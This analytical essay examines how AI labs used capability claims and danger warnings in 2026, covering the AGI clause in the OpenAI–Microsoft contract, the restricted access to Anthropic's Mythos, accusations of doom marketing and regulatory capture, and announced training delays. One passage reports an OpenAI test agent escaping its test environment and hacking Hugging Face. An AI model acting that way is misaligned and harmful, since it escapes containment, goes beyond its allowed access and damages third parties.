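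The argument about earning trust also applies better to published research than to secret tests. Cryptographers trust a system when they know that capable people have tried and failed to break it. The review panel asked labs to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. Publishing the failed attacks would reassure people about the systems that resisted, but leaving a system out could reveal that it had been broken.

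It isn't clear whether the labs did what the NSA asked. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took the joint statement as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing. But the companies also wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Those steps would be consistent with moving the work into a small team, as the NSA reportedly wanted. VandeHei couldn't establish whether every lab had paused.

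### Responsible disclosure or a show of strength?

Security researchers have a long-standing practice called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before the public gets the details. Much of what the labs did fits this practice. They went to the government first, withheld the method and recommended a remedy that anyone could start using.

A more suspicious reading is that the labs wanted to show the government that it couldn't manage without them. In September, experts and former government evaluators had raised a similar concern about the labs' public warnings in general, telling the Associated Press that the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). The joint statement did include an argument for letting their research continue,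 when the NSA had reportedly asked them to pause it.

Many of the facts fit both readings. A responsible lab and a lab that wanted the NSA to depend on it would both brief the agency privately, publish a joint statement with official approval, and point out that foreign labs might make the same discovery.

The months of silence fit responsible disclosure somewhat better. If VandeHei's dates are right, Anthropic had reported some of this progress well before it sold shares to the public on 19 November, and it didn't use the unpublished findings to impress investors. But alarming findings might have scared investors away, so the silence may also have helped the company commercially. When the companies did speak, they played down the danger, which a lab trying to frighten the government would have less reason to do, at least in public.

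There is little sign that the disclosure won Anthropic better terms. The Defense Department kept the company designated as a supply-chain risk throughout the autumn, while the NSA, one of the department's own agencies, was apparently receiving some of Anthropic's most sensitive findings. OpenAI had similar results, which may have limited what either company could ask for, since the government could turn to the other. The labs may have gained some freedom to continue their research, but nobody outside knows what limits they accepted in return.

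### Countries outside the circle

Britain was closer to the secret than most countries, but its government was still responding to decisions made in Washington. In *NCSC advises urgent action on migration to post-quantum cryptography*, Richard Horne, chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cited the previous day's American advisory and repeated the British target of 1 January 2031 for the most important work. Whitehouse called the timetable sufficient, while the opposition leader, Kemi Badenoch, said it was too long. British voters could not judge who was right because the information that would settle the question was secret.

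Other governments had only the public statements. They can adopt the post-quantum standards without knowing what the labs found, because the standards are published, but choosing where to begin is harder. A country that knew which algorithm was weakest could replace it first. Whitehouse compared the upgrade to fixing the Y2K bug, when organisations had to update systems around the world before the year 2000, and said it meant touching every piece of software that communicates over the internet (LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk' as spy chiefs and tech bosses*).

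A government could try to find the weakness itself, but the most capable models belong to American companies. The export controls in June showed how quickly Washington could cut off foreign users. An ally that relies on an American model to test its own defences could lose access to that model when it needs to check a warning. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to press other leaders for international limits on AI at the G20 summit in Miami, and again when Britain leads the group next year.

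## How are capability claims used with business partners and customers?

Labs use capability claims to renegotiate contracts, attract partners and persuade customers to wait for a better product. For almost seven years, OpenAI could have cut off Microsoft, its largest outside investor, from its newest technology by declaring that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI never made that declaration, but no other capability claim had as much contractual force. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights in April 2026, partly to remove the risk of losing access.

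### What the AGI clause allowed

AGI usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work, but there is no agreed test for it. OpenAI's charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft first invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only some of its "pre-AGI" technologies (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). According to VentureBeat, the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms wouldn't cover AGI. This clause was meant to stop a single profit-driven company from controlling a technology that might change the world.

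People could easily disagree about whether a model meets the charter's definition. Suppose an AI model outperforms people at 60 of 100 kinds of work, but those 60 account for only 40 per cent of the economy's output. The model meets the definition only if "most" refers to the number of kinds of work rather than their value.

Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 added a second test, called "sufficient AGI". According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarises reporting by The Information, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if the board found OpenAI's technology capable of earning the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. For the earliest investors, those profits totalled about $100 billion. The technology only had to be capable of earning the money, so OpenAI could meet the test even though it was making a loss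 and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. But Microsoft had to approve the method of calculation, so the board couldn't choose a flattering forecast on its own.

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's own part of the target was $92 billion, a figure that emerged in court in May 2026 during Elon Musk's case against both companies. According to California Insider, the amount would also rise with inflation and by a further 20 per cent a year from 2025. The financial test therefore became harder to pass each year, and four 20 per cent increases would take Microsoft's part to about $191 billion (92 × 1.2⁴) even without inflation.

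The contract was secret, and accounts of it differ. According to The Decoder, one source told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed until 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If that is right, the AGI clause was a weaker threat than most reports suggested, but Microsoft still tried hard to remove it.

### Why a vague definition was useful

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm to raise more money and perhaps sell shares to the public. Microsoft could veto the plan and withheld its approval. It wanted the AGI clause removed and its rights extended beyond 2030, while OpenAI wanted to reduce Microsoft's existing 20 per cent share of OpenAI's revenue. According to a person familiar with the negotiations, some OpenAI executives had come to see the clause as a way to get a better contract.

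The two chief executives also disagreed about AGI in ways that suited their companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that it was near. Satya Nadella of Microsoft dismissed such talk as hype and said the real test would be whether the world economy grew by 10 per cent a year. Both may have believed what they said, but anyone who knew about their companies' contract had reason to discount both opinions.

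In June 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had not published an internal paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". Sources told the magazine that the paper's concrete claims about capabilities could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI. Kylie Robison, one of the reporters, said in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *WIRED's Kylie Robison on the OpenAI AGI paper suppression* (2025) that people inside OpenAI had said it was withheld because of the Microsoft negotiations. OpenAI replied that the five levels were an early attempt at classifying stages of AI and that the document was not a scientific research paper. Both explanations could be true, since the paper may have been unfinished as well as inconvenient.

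The idea of five levels was public by July 2024, when Fortune (2024) described Level 4 as AI that could help make inventions and asked at which level AGI would begin. A detailed paper might have answered that question. If OpenAI's researchers had written that AGI required abilities its models lacked, Microsoft could have quoted them in court to challenge an early declaration of AGI. Ordinary sellers gain from a clear standard that their product meets, but OpenAI also judged whether its product met the standard, so a clear one would have limited what it could claim.

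OpenAI also had some control over how much Microsoft learned about its methods, despite their contract. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, reportedly complained for weeks that OpenAI wasn't meeting its obligations to share technology. Microsoft's teams struggled to understand how OpenAI had trained models to reason in writing before answering. Holding back this knowledge made it harder for Microsoft to build a substitute and kept it more dependent on the partnership. The Wall Street Journal reported that a term barring Microsoft from developing AGI itself until 2030 also limited its alternatives.

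### From the board's word to an expert panel

OpenAI and Microsoft settled their dispute over OpenAI's restructuring on 28 October 2025. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. It could also pursue AGI alone or with other partners. In return, Microsoft supported the restructuring, which gave it a stake of about 27 per cent, worth roughly $135 billion.

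Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, called the panel a win for Microsoft, which had reportedly worried that OpenAI would use one impressive model to declare AGI early. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out that neither company named the panel's members or published the criteria they would use. Outside judges make a claim more credible only if the company making the claim can't choose sympathetic ones.

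A verified declaration would still have been valuable to OpenAI because it would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its roughly 20 per cent share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft would also have lost its rights to confidential research methods, though those rights were due to expire by 2030.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition and the process hadn't changed, but two months later they abandoned both. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032, but OpenAI could now license the same technology to others.

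| Date | Who would decide that OpenAI had reached AGI | What Microsoft stood to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Rights to the AGI system |
| 2023, "sufficient AGI" | The board, using a method Microsoft had approved | Exclusive rights |
| October 2025 | An expert panel, after OpenAI had declared it | Exclusive rights, the revenue share and some research rights |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

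An example shows how much each change reduced the value of a claim. Suppose Larkfield has a similar contract with a partner that would lose 100 if Larkfield declared AGI, and that a court would uphold a false declaration one time in four. The partner expects a false claim to cost it 25, so it would pay up to 25 to avoid one. If the contract is changed so that the partner would lose only 40 and a panel would uphold a false claim one time in ten, the expected cost falls to 4. If a court or a panel would always uphold a true claim, the cost of a true claim falls from 100 to 40. The panel therefore removes most of the value of bluffing but leaves a lab some reward for a real breakthrough. Under terms like those of April 2026, neither a true claim nor a false one is worth anything in the contract.

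### Did the clause give OpenAI leverage?

The AGI clause probably gave OpenAI leverage over Microsoft, although OpenAI never declared AGI. A person familiar with Microsoft's position said it had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty" and no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). This is evidence of leverage because Microsoft's side named the threat as a reason for its concession. However, the source was anonymous and had an interest in presenting the deal as a good exchange.

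A dispute over Amazon, not the clause, was the immediate cause of the April negotiations. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service as part of a $50 billion arrangement, and Microsoft thought this might break their contract and was considering legal action. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Altman and Nadella negotiated the changes personally. OpenAI gained the right to sell through any cloud provider. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI 20 per cent of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models, but continued to collect its own share of OpenAI's revenue.

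Exclusivity may also have been worth less to Microsoft than it seemed. When Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive role as OpenAI's cloud provider in October, the technology analyst Zeus Kerravala told Nolan that Microsoft had already been struggling to supply enough computing. Microsoft may therefore have given up an exclusivity that was losing value to remove a threat that was growing as OpenAI's models improved.

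OpenAI's leverage was unusual because it came from the right to make a claim rather than from a capability it had demonstrated. In the bargaining model described earlier, a demonstration changes what the other side expects to lose. Here the contract had already set what the other side would lose, and only the probability of that loss was uncertain.

### Who got to use Mythos

A lab can also gain from a capability by deciding who may use it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company did this with Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability had alarmed the US government. The project began on 7 April with 11 outside partners. Three sell cloud computing (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four make devices, chips or network equipment (Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom), and two sell security software (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The other two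 were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, which they could use to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software.

Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Once these ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A job with 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens would therefore cost $375, and the credits would cover about 267,000 such jobs. Split equally, the credits would come to just under $2 million per participant. Anthropic valued them at its own prices, so they probably cost it less than $100 million to provide. It also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations.

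The partners gained most where they could repair software that only they used. Suppose two competing banks each have 100 undiscovered flaws in their systems, 60 in software they share, such as the operating system, and 40 in programs they wrote themselves. If one bank is a partner and uses Mythos to find all of its flaws, the makers of the shared software will repair the 60 for both banks. The other bank will still have the 40 flaws in its own programs, and may not know about them when attackers get a similar model.

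Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had more to gain, because early experience with Mythos could help them improve their products before excluded competitors had seen the model. Many partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks when Anthropic announced it, so they had time to plan for a change in hacking that other companies learned about from the news.

The arrangement helped Anthropic too. Its partners could report how the model performed on real software, which is better evidence than a demonstration Anthropic staged. But an organisation that receives free credits and hopes to keep its access has a reason not to criticise Anthropic publicly. Partners could also cause problems for Anthropic. Amazon's cloud business was a launch partner, yet the report by Amazon's researchers on a later model led to the shutdown in June.

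On 6 October Anthropic replaced this small group with a wider programme. Qualifying security teams can apply for one of three tiers of access, with fewer automatic blocks than ordinary customers face. The programme covers Claude Mythos 5.1 and the Opus and Sonnet models. The original participants moved to a tier called Specialized Access. The change reduced the advantage of having been chosen in April, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

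### How quickly rivals caught up

OpenAI responded to Mythos with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for security work, and then with GPT-5.5. Both came out before late June, when OpenAI was already preparing to release GPT-5.6, so Anthropic's main competitor had responded twice in less than 12 weeks. Only outside tests can show how close these models were to Mythos in ability, but even a slightly weaker model gives a company excluded from Mythos an alternative.

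This kind of competition limits what a lab can demand for early access. Suppose Larkfield's security model would save a company £100,000 a week until a competitor releases an equivalent. Early access is worth £5.2 million to the company if that takes a year, but only £1 million if it takes ten weeks. A lab that expects rivals to catch up quickly may do better by giving well-chosen partners free access, as Anthropic did at first, because partners who have built their security work around the model may stay when alternatives appear.

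### Announcing a product before customers can buy it

Software companies have long announced products well before they were ready. When such a product arrives very late or never, people in the industry call it vaporware. The announcement can still lead customers to put off buying a competitor's product while they wait.

Suppose a customer needs a coding assistant for three years. A competitor sells one today that is worth £60,000 a year to the customer after paying for it. Larkfield promises a better one in a year's time, worth £100,000 a year, and switching from one product to the other would cost £90,000. The customer has three choices:

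- buying the competitor's assistant and keeping it, for a total of £180,000
- buying it and switching after a year, for £60,000 + £200,000 − £90,000 = £170,000
- doing without for a year and then buying Larkfield's, for £200,000.

If the customer believes the promise, waiting is best, and the competitor loses a sale to a product that doesn't exist yet. If Larkfield fails to deliver, the customer can buy the competitor's assistant a year late and get £120,000. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the customer thinks Larkfield is more than 75 per cent likely to keep its promise. A lab with a record of late releases would struggle to persuade anyone to wait.

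The cost of switching matters as much as trust. If it were only £20,000, the customer could buy the competitor's assistant now, switch in a year and get £240,000 in total, so the competitor wouldn't lose its first year of sales because of the announcement. Many companies that use AI models can move to another one fairly cheaply, especially if the same cloud provider sells both. This has become easier since April, because OpenAI has been free to sell through other clouds. Announcements should have more effect on customers who have to retrain staff or repeat a long security review before they can switch.

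Early announcements are also more powerful when a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. *Installed Base and Compatibility*, a 1986 paper by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, found that an announcement can decide whether a new technology replaces an old one, because customers who wait for the new one don't add to the old one's users. Even a true announcement can harm people who have already bought the old product.

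Dozens of organisations were using Mythos when Anthropic announced it, so it wasn't vaporware. But most customers could only read about it, and Anthropic said it didn't plan to make that version generally available. A company choosing a security product in April might still have signed a shorter contract in case something like Mythos soon went on sale.

### How investors react

Economists use event studies to estimate how much investors think an announcement matters. An event study compares how far a share price moved with how far it would normally have moved that day. Suppose a software company's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. If the market falls by 1 per cent on the day of an AI announcement, the shares should fall by 1.2 per cent. If they fall by 6.2 per cent, the other 5 percentage points are the "abnormal" change, which the announcement might explain.

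In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang studied how the release of ChatGPT affected share prices. After the release, shares in companies whose employees did many tasks that such a system could help with or take over returned about 0.4 percentage points more per day than shares in companies whose employees did few. Investors apparently expected the first group to benefit from cheaper or more productive work.

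Companies that sell software can be hurt by the same progress. In February 2026, shares in software companies and legal publishers fell sharply after Anthropic released plug-ins that let its Claude Cowork assistant do legal and other office work. Customers could try these tools, so investors had more than Anthropic's claims to go on, but they still had to guess how much business the tools would eventually take. A fall that spreads across an industry over several weeks is also hard to attribute to one release, because other news arrives in the meantime.

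It is similarly difficult to tell how much investors valued the October 2025 change to the AGI clause, which meant that OpenAI could no longer declare AGI without a panel's agreement. Microsoft's shares rose by 2 per cent on the day of the announcement, adding about $80 billion to a company worth roughly $4 trillion. Part of the rise may reflect relief at the change. But the same announcement gave Microsoft a $135 billion stake and a promise that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of its cloud services, and Microsoft was due to report its earnings the next day.

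## Are warnings of danger a form of marketing?

Warnings of danger can work as marketing, but marketing alone doesn't explain what Anthropic did in 2026. The company kept warning people after its warnings had helped officials justify the June shutdown, and it supported some rules that a firm seeking protection from rivals would normally oppose. But many of its warnings required little sacrifice. Outsiders could check few details of the pauses and delays that Anthropic and OpenAI announced that year, and one much-publicised delay may have postponed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

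### What the critics allege

Critics accuse labs of using fear to impress customers, to obtain rules that shut out competitors, or to hide a shortage of computing power. Each accusation needs its own evidence, because a lab could be guilty of only one.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus are among those who argue that warnings of danger advertise a product's power. A company that calls its own product frightening arouses less suspicion than one that boasts, because it seems to be admitting a problem. Critics call this "doom marketing", which Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) explains as hyping products as so good that they're bad. Even an accurate warning can be an advertisement. If Larkfield's model really can find flaws in water-treatment software, warning about it promotes the model to security agencies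 around the world.

Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, drawing partly on Marcus's work, that Anthropic had presented steady progress as a catastrophe. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman had called the company's decision to withhold Mythos a "terrifying warning sign", and worried readers thought AI had only just learned to find software flaws. But Anthropic had already reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found more than 500 previously unknown flaws. Opus had scored 66.6 per cent on a cybersecurity benchmark and Mythos scored 83.1 per cent, which Newport considered an incremental gain. However, Mythos failed about half as many tasks as Opus, which makes the improvement look larger.

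Friedman's column also illustrates what Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, called "criti-hype" in 2021. Criti-hype is criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims but presents them as threats instead of promises. A critic who warns that an app can control people's minds, for example, is repeating what the app's maker would like advertisers to believe. Vinsel was writing mainly about academics and journalists. AI companies may also write the warnings themselves, which newspapers then spread for free.

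In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made a different accusation against Anthropic. He said the company had a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Sacks's theory is that fear persuades governments to adopt rules that Anthropic can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't.

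Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains how this could work. An audit costs roughly the same whatever the size of the company. If it costs £10 million a year, a lab with revenue of £20 billion spends 0.05 per cent of its revenue on audits, while a start-up with £20 million spends half. As a precedent, Townhall cites the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airlines in 40 years. It also notes that some of Anthropic's investors fund AI safety groups, and quotes Sacks's complaint that the evaluator METR is "intertwined" with the company's investors and staff. Those ties could help Anthropic shape the rules, but they could also exist because people who feared AI funded both safety groups and the lab they considered most careful.

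A lab may also say it is withholding a model for safety when it lacks the chips to run it for everyone. Serving millions of customers takes far more computing than serving 50 organisations, so outsiders can't always tell which reason is the real one. Labs need a great deal of computing. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers since late 2025.

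### How Amodei replied

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings were feeding a public backlash against AI, and especially data centres. If Baker is right, the warnings are poor advertising for the industry, though they could still impress a bank looking for security software.

In reply, Amodei blamed the hostility less on warnings than on "a crisis of trust", in which ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of finding new ways to cheat them (The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026)). He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they hadn't yet delivered the promised benefits, such as curing cancer.

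Amodei answered the charge of capture by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading labs and give smaller competitors an advantage. The Tribune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejects claim AI regulation would concentrate power* reports that he cited California's SB 53 and an earlier bill, SB 1047, which exempt companies below certain levels of revenue or training spending. The start-up with £20 million in revenue would pay nothing for audits under such an exemption.

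The exemptions don't protect a large competitor. Townhall considers Meta the most exposed because it releases models that anyone can download. But Meta made more than $60 billion in profit the previous year and could easily afford an audit. A rule would hurt Meta more if it required approval for each release, since a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it.

In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) accepts that big companies can comply with rules more easily, but points out that San Francisco regulates food safety and still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Sacks answers that a testing agency would create long queues and hold American labs back while Chinese labs carried on.

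Albergotti thought that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark believe their own warnings. The commentator Liron Shapira agreed that Anthropic's staff are worried, but argued that the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can solve, because this makes building the technology seem acceptable.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about how a lab will behave when its interests conflict with its warnings.

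| Explanation | What the lab should do | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Stress danger to people who might buy its products or shares, and stop when warnings become expensive | Sounded calmer in its share prospectus than in its essays, and kept warning after the June shutdown |
| Regulatory capture | Support rules that burden rivals more than itself, and avoid liability | Supported exemptions for small firms and opposed weakening existing liability |
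| Shortage of computing | Release a model once there are enough chips, whether or not the safeguards are ready | Restricted Mythos even from customers willing to pay a high price |
| Sincere fear | Give up sales or part of its lead, even when few people are watching | Delayed several models, though it is the main source for what this cost |

Anthropic's share prospectus does not fit well with the charge that warnings of danger are advertising. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was trying to sound as normal as possible and playing the danger down. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* found warnings of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the filing, but companies going public commonly list every risk their lawyers can think of, because the law punishes omissions. If Anthropic had believed that warnings of danger help sell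 shares, it would probably have put more of them in the main pitch.

Townhall's argument about liability also looks weaker than it did in September. Townhall expected liability to cost Anthropic more than audits would, because it grows with the harm a lab's products do, and noted that Amodei had left it out of an essay that month. In November, Amodei wrote that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect them from lawsuits (thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). This counts only modestly against the charge, because he was defending existing law rather than offering to bear a new cost. Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws, which is harder to interpret because complying with many different laws is another fixed cost that large companies can bear more easily.

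The way Anthropic sold Mythos is evidence against the theory that it limited access because it had too few chips. A company short of chips can raise its price until demand falls. Anthropic set a high price for the organisations it had chosen and refused to sell to anyone else at any price, which fits a fear of misuse better than a shortage of chips.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A better test is whether the lab backed its warnings with costly signals, which are actions an insincere lab would be unwilling to take. Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal in 1997, and Kai Quek added two more in 2021. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

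| Kind of signal | When the lab pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public promise not to release a model before it passes a test |
| Sunk costs | At the start, with no way to get the money back | Sales lost by postponing a finished model |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, for as long as the commitment lasts | Access for outside evaluators, month after month |
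| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the money by what it does later | Security work that also protects the lab from theft |

A reducible cost can reveal a lab's intentions if only a careful lab would recover the money. Suppose Larkfield spends £50 million on a secure system for its most dangerous models and gets publicity worth £30 million. If it uses the system, it also avoids £40 million in expected losses from theft, so it gains £20 million overall. A lab that only wanted the publicity would lose £20 million by building the system and not using it, so it wouldn't build it.

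In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) used the four kinds to study how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identified two difficulties that also apply to labs. First, a cost that looks large today may be trivial compared with what the sender could gain from much more powerful AI. If breaking a promise would cost Larkfield £1 billion in lost business, it wouldn't break the promise to win a £100 million contract, but it might do so to gain a technological lead worth £100 billion. Second, the sender's aims may change, either because new people take charge or because power changes those already in charge.

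### The delays before 2026 and the cost of holding back Mythos

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei responded to the cynical view that the company's mission was "all marketing" by citing the delayed release of the first version of Claude. Anthropic had held it back for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and didn't want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and won the public's attention.

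Anthropic's delay was a sunk cost, and in hindsight an enormous one. But nobody knew beforehand how popular ChatGPT would be, so the loss Anthropic knowingly accepted was probably much smaller. On the other hand, few people had heard of the company then, so it couldn't expect much publicity for its restraint. That makes the delay better evidence of motive than a pause announced in a press release.

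In October 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. The restricted release partly made up for this loss by bringing the company influential partners and helping its relations with the White House. A lab interested only in publicity might therefore also have held its model back, though perhaps not for so long.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

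In June 2026, days after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, on the condition that its global peers agreed and a way was found to enforce the agreement. Investors had little reason to worry, since Anthropic wouldn't have to slow down unless its competitors did too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, describes this as a promise the company would never have to keep.

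A lab that was truly frightened might have set the same condition. *Racing to the Precipice* explains that if a lab slows down alone, a less careful competitor could overtake it. The call committed Anthropic to almost nothing, so it is weak evidence for either view of the company's motives.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), committing Anthropic to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, whether or not other labs did the same. This is an instalment cost, and a risky one, because the company can't know what the evaluators will find. OpenAI made the same commitment within a day. Amodei also proposed that labs in democratic countries slow down together, which he said they could do without sacrificing commercial advantage. If he was right, supporting the proposal required little sacrifice.

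In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support for a slowdown, but President Trump rejected it. With the government opposed, executives could endorse one with little risk of having to carry it out.

The first results of the closer access came on 5 November, when four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic reported that it was improving its models very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, as measured by scores on well-specified tests. They attributed most of the speedup to help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. The finding alarmed people who fear that AI will escape human control, but the faster progress may have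 pleased investors, who were about to be offered shares in the company.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and make the model's behaviour more reliable. Anthropic was also moving well over 100 people to safety and security work and postponing the general release of some models until it could better detect misuse (Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*).

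These steps could be expensive. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old, so it depends on releasing new ones quickly. Its revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the delay reduced that by 10 per cent for six weeks, the company would lose nearly $800 million in revenue. The loss could be much lower, since the company kept selling its existing models.

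Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. The best evidence that the delay is real is Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October, which disclosed a delay of "more than a month". A false statement there could have brought legal penalties. But this also means Anthropic told investors about the delay five weeks before presenting it to the public as an example of responsible leadership.

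Anthropic's delay in training its new model may do little to postpone danger. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a figure Lifland thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime and can use any improvements it finds once the main training starts. Amodei accepted that this would make up some, but far from all, of the lost time (Profile, *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*).

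The estimate measures the benefit to the public rather than the cost to Anthropic, and a signal's credibility depends on the cost. A delay that costs a company hundreds of millions of dollars can show that the company is sincere, even if it makes the world only slightly safer and is therefore an inefficient way to reduce risk.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this promise while AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Using the same forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the wait would delay AI that far surpasses humans by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep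 using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

The waiting period is an instalment cost, since Anthropic must wait again with every new model. But Amodei called it an experiment, so the company could drop it without clearly breaking its word. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the promise to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

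### OpenAI's two-week pause

OpenAI's pause had a more obvious cause. In July an AI agent OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. On 18 August OpenAI announced it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks to improve security, and that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. It had also found that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026)).

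The policy had constrained OpenAI to some extent, because ignoring a published threshold would have embarrassed the company. OpenAI also could not recover the lost training time. It expanded the automatic monitoring of its models too, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing that the monitored work requires. This continuing use of extra computing is hard to explain as a way of saving scarce chips. By contrast, Anthropic's delay in November could have freed chips for paying customers, and outsiders can't rule this out without seeing how the company used the chips.

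The pause is weak evidence of unusual caution, though. Any company whose software had just attacked another business would have a reason to stop and repair its security, if only to avoid a second attack and a lawsuit. OpenAI also didn't tell Reuters when the two weeks had begun (Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*), so outsiders couldn't check which work the pause had interrupted. The company doesn't seem to have lost much ground. In a review of Anthropic's prospectus, thezvi mentioned how impressive Astra was when explaining why Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter.

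### Do warnings influence investors, voters and buyers?

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent, to $106.45, on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The warning may not have caused the rise. The shares had already risen about 24 per cent from their low of $73.85 on 25 November. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was also adding Anthropic at the end of trading on the day of the announcement, so funds that copy its indexes had to buy the shares. The shares were up about 7 per cent in the morning and 11 per cent by early afternoon, which would fit buying before the close. Investors who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay.

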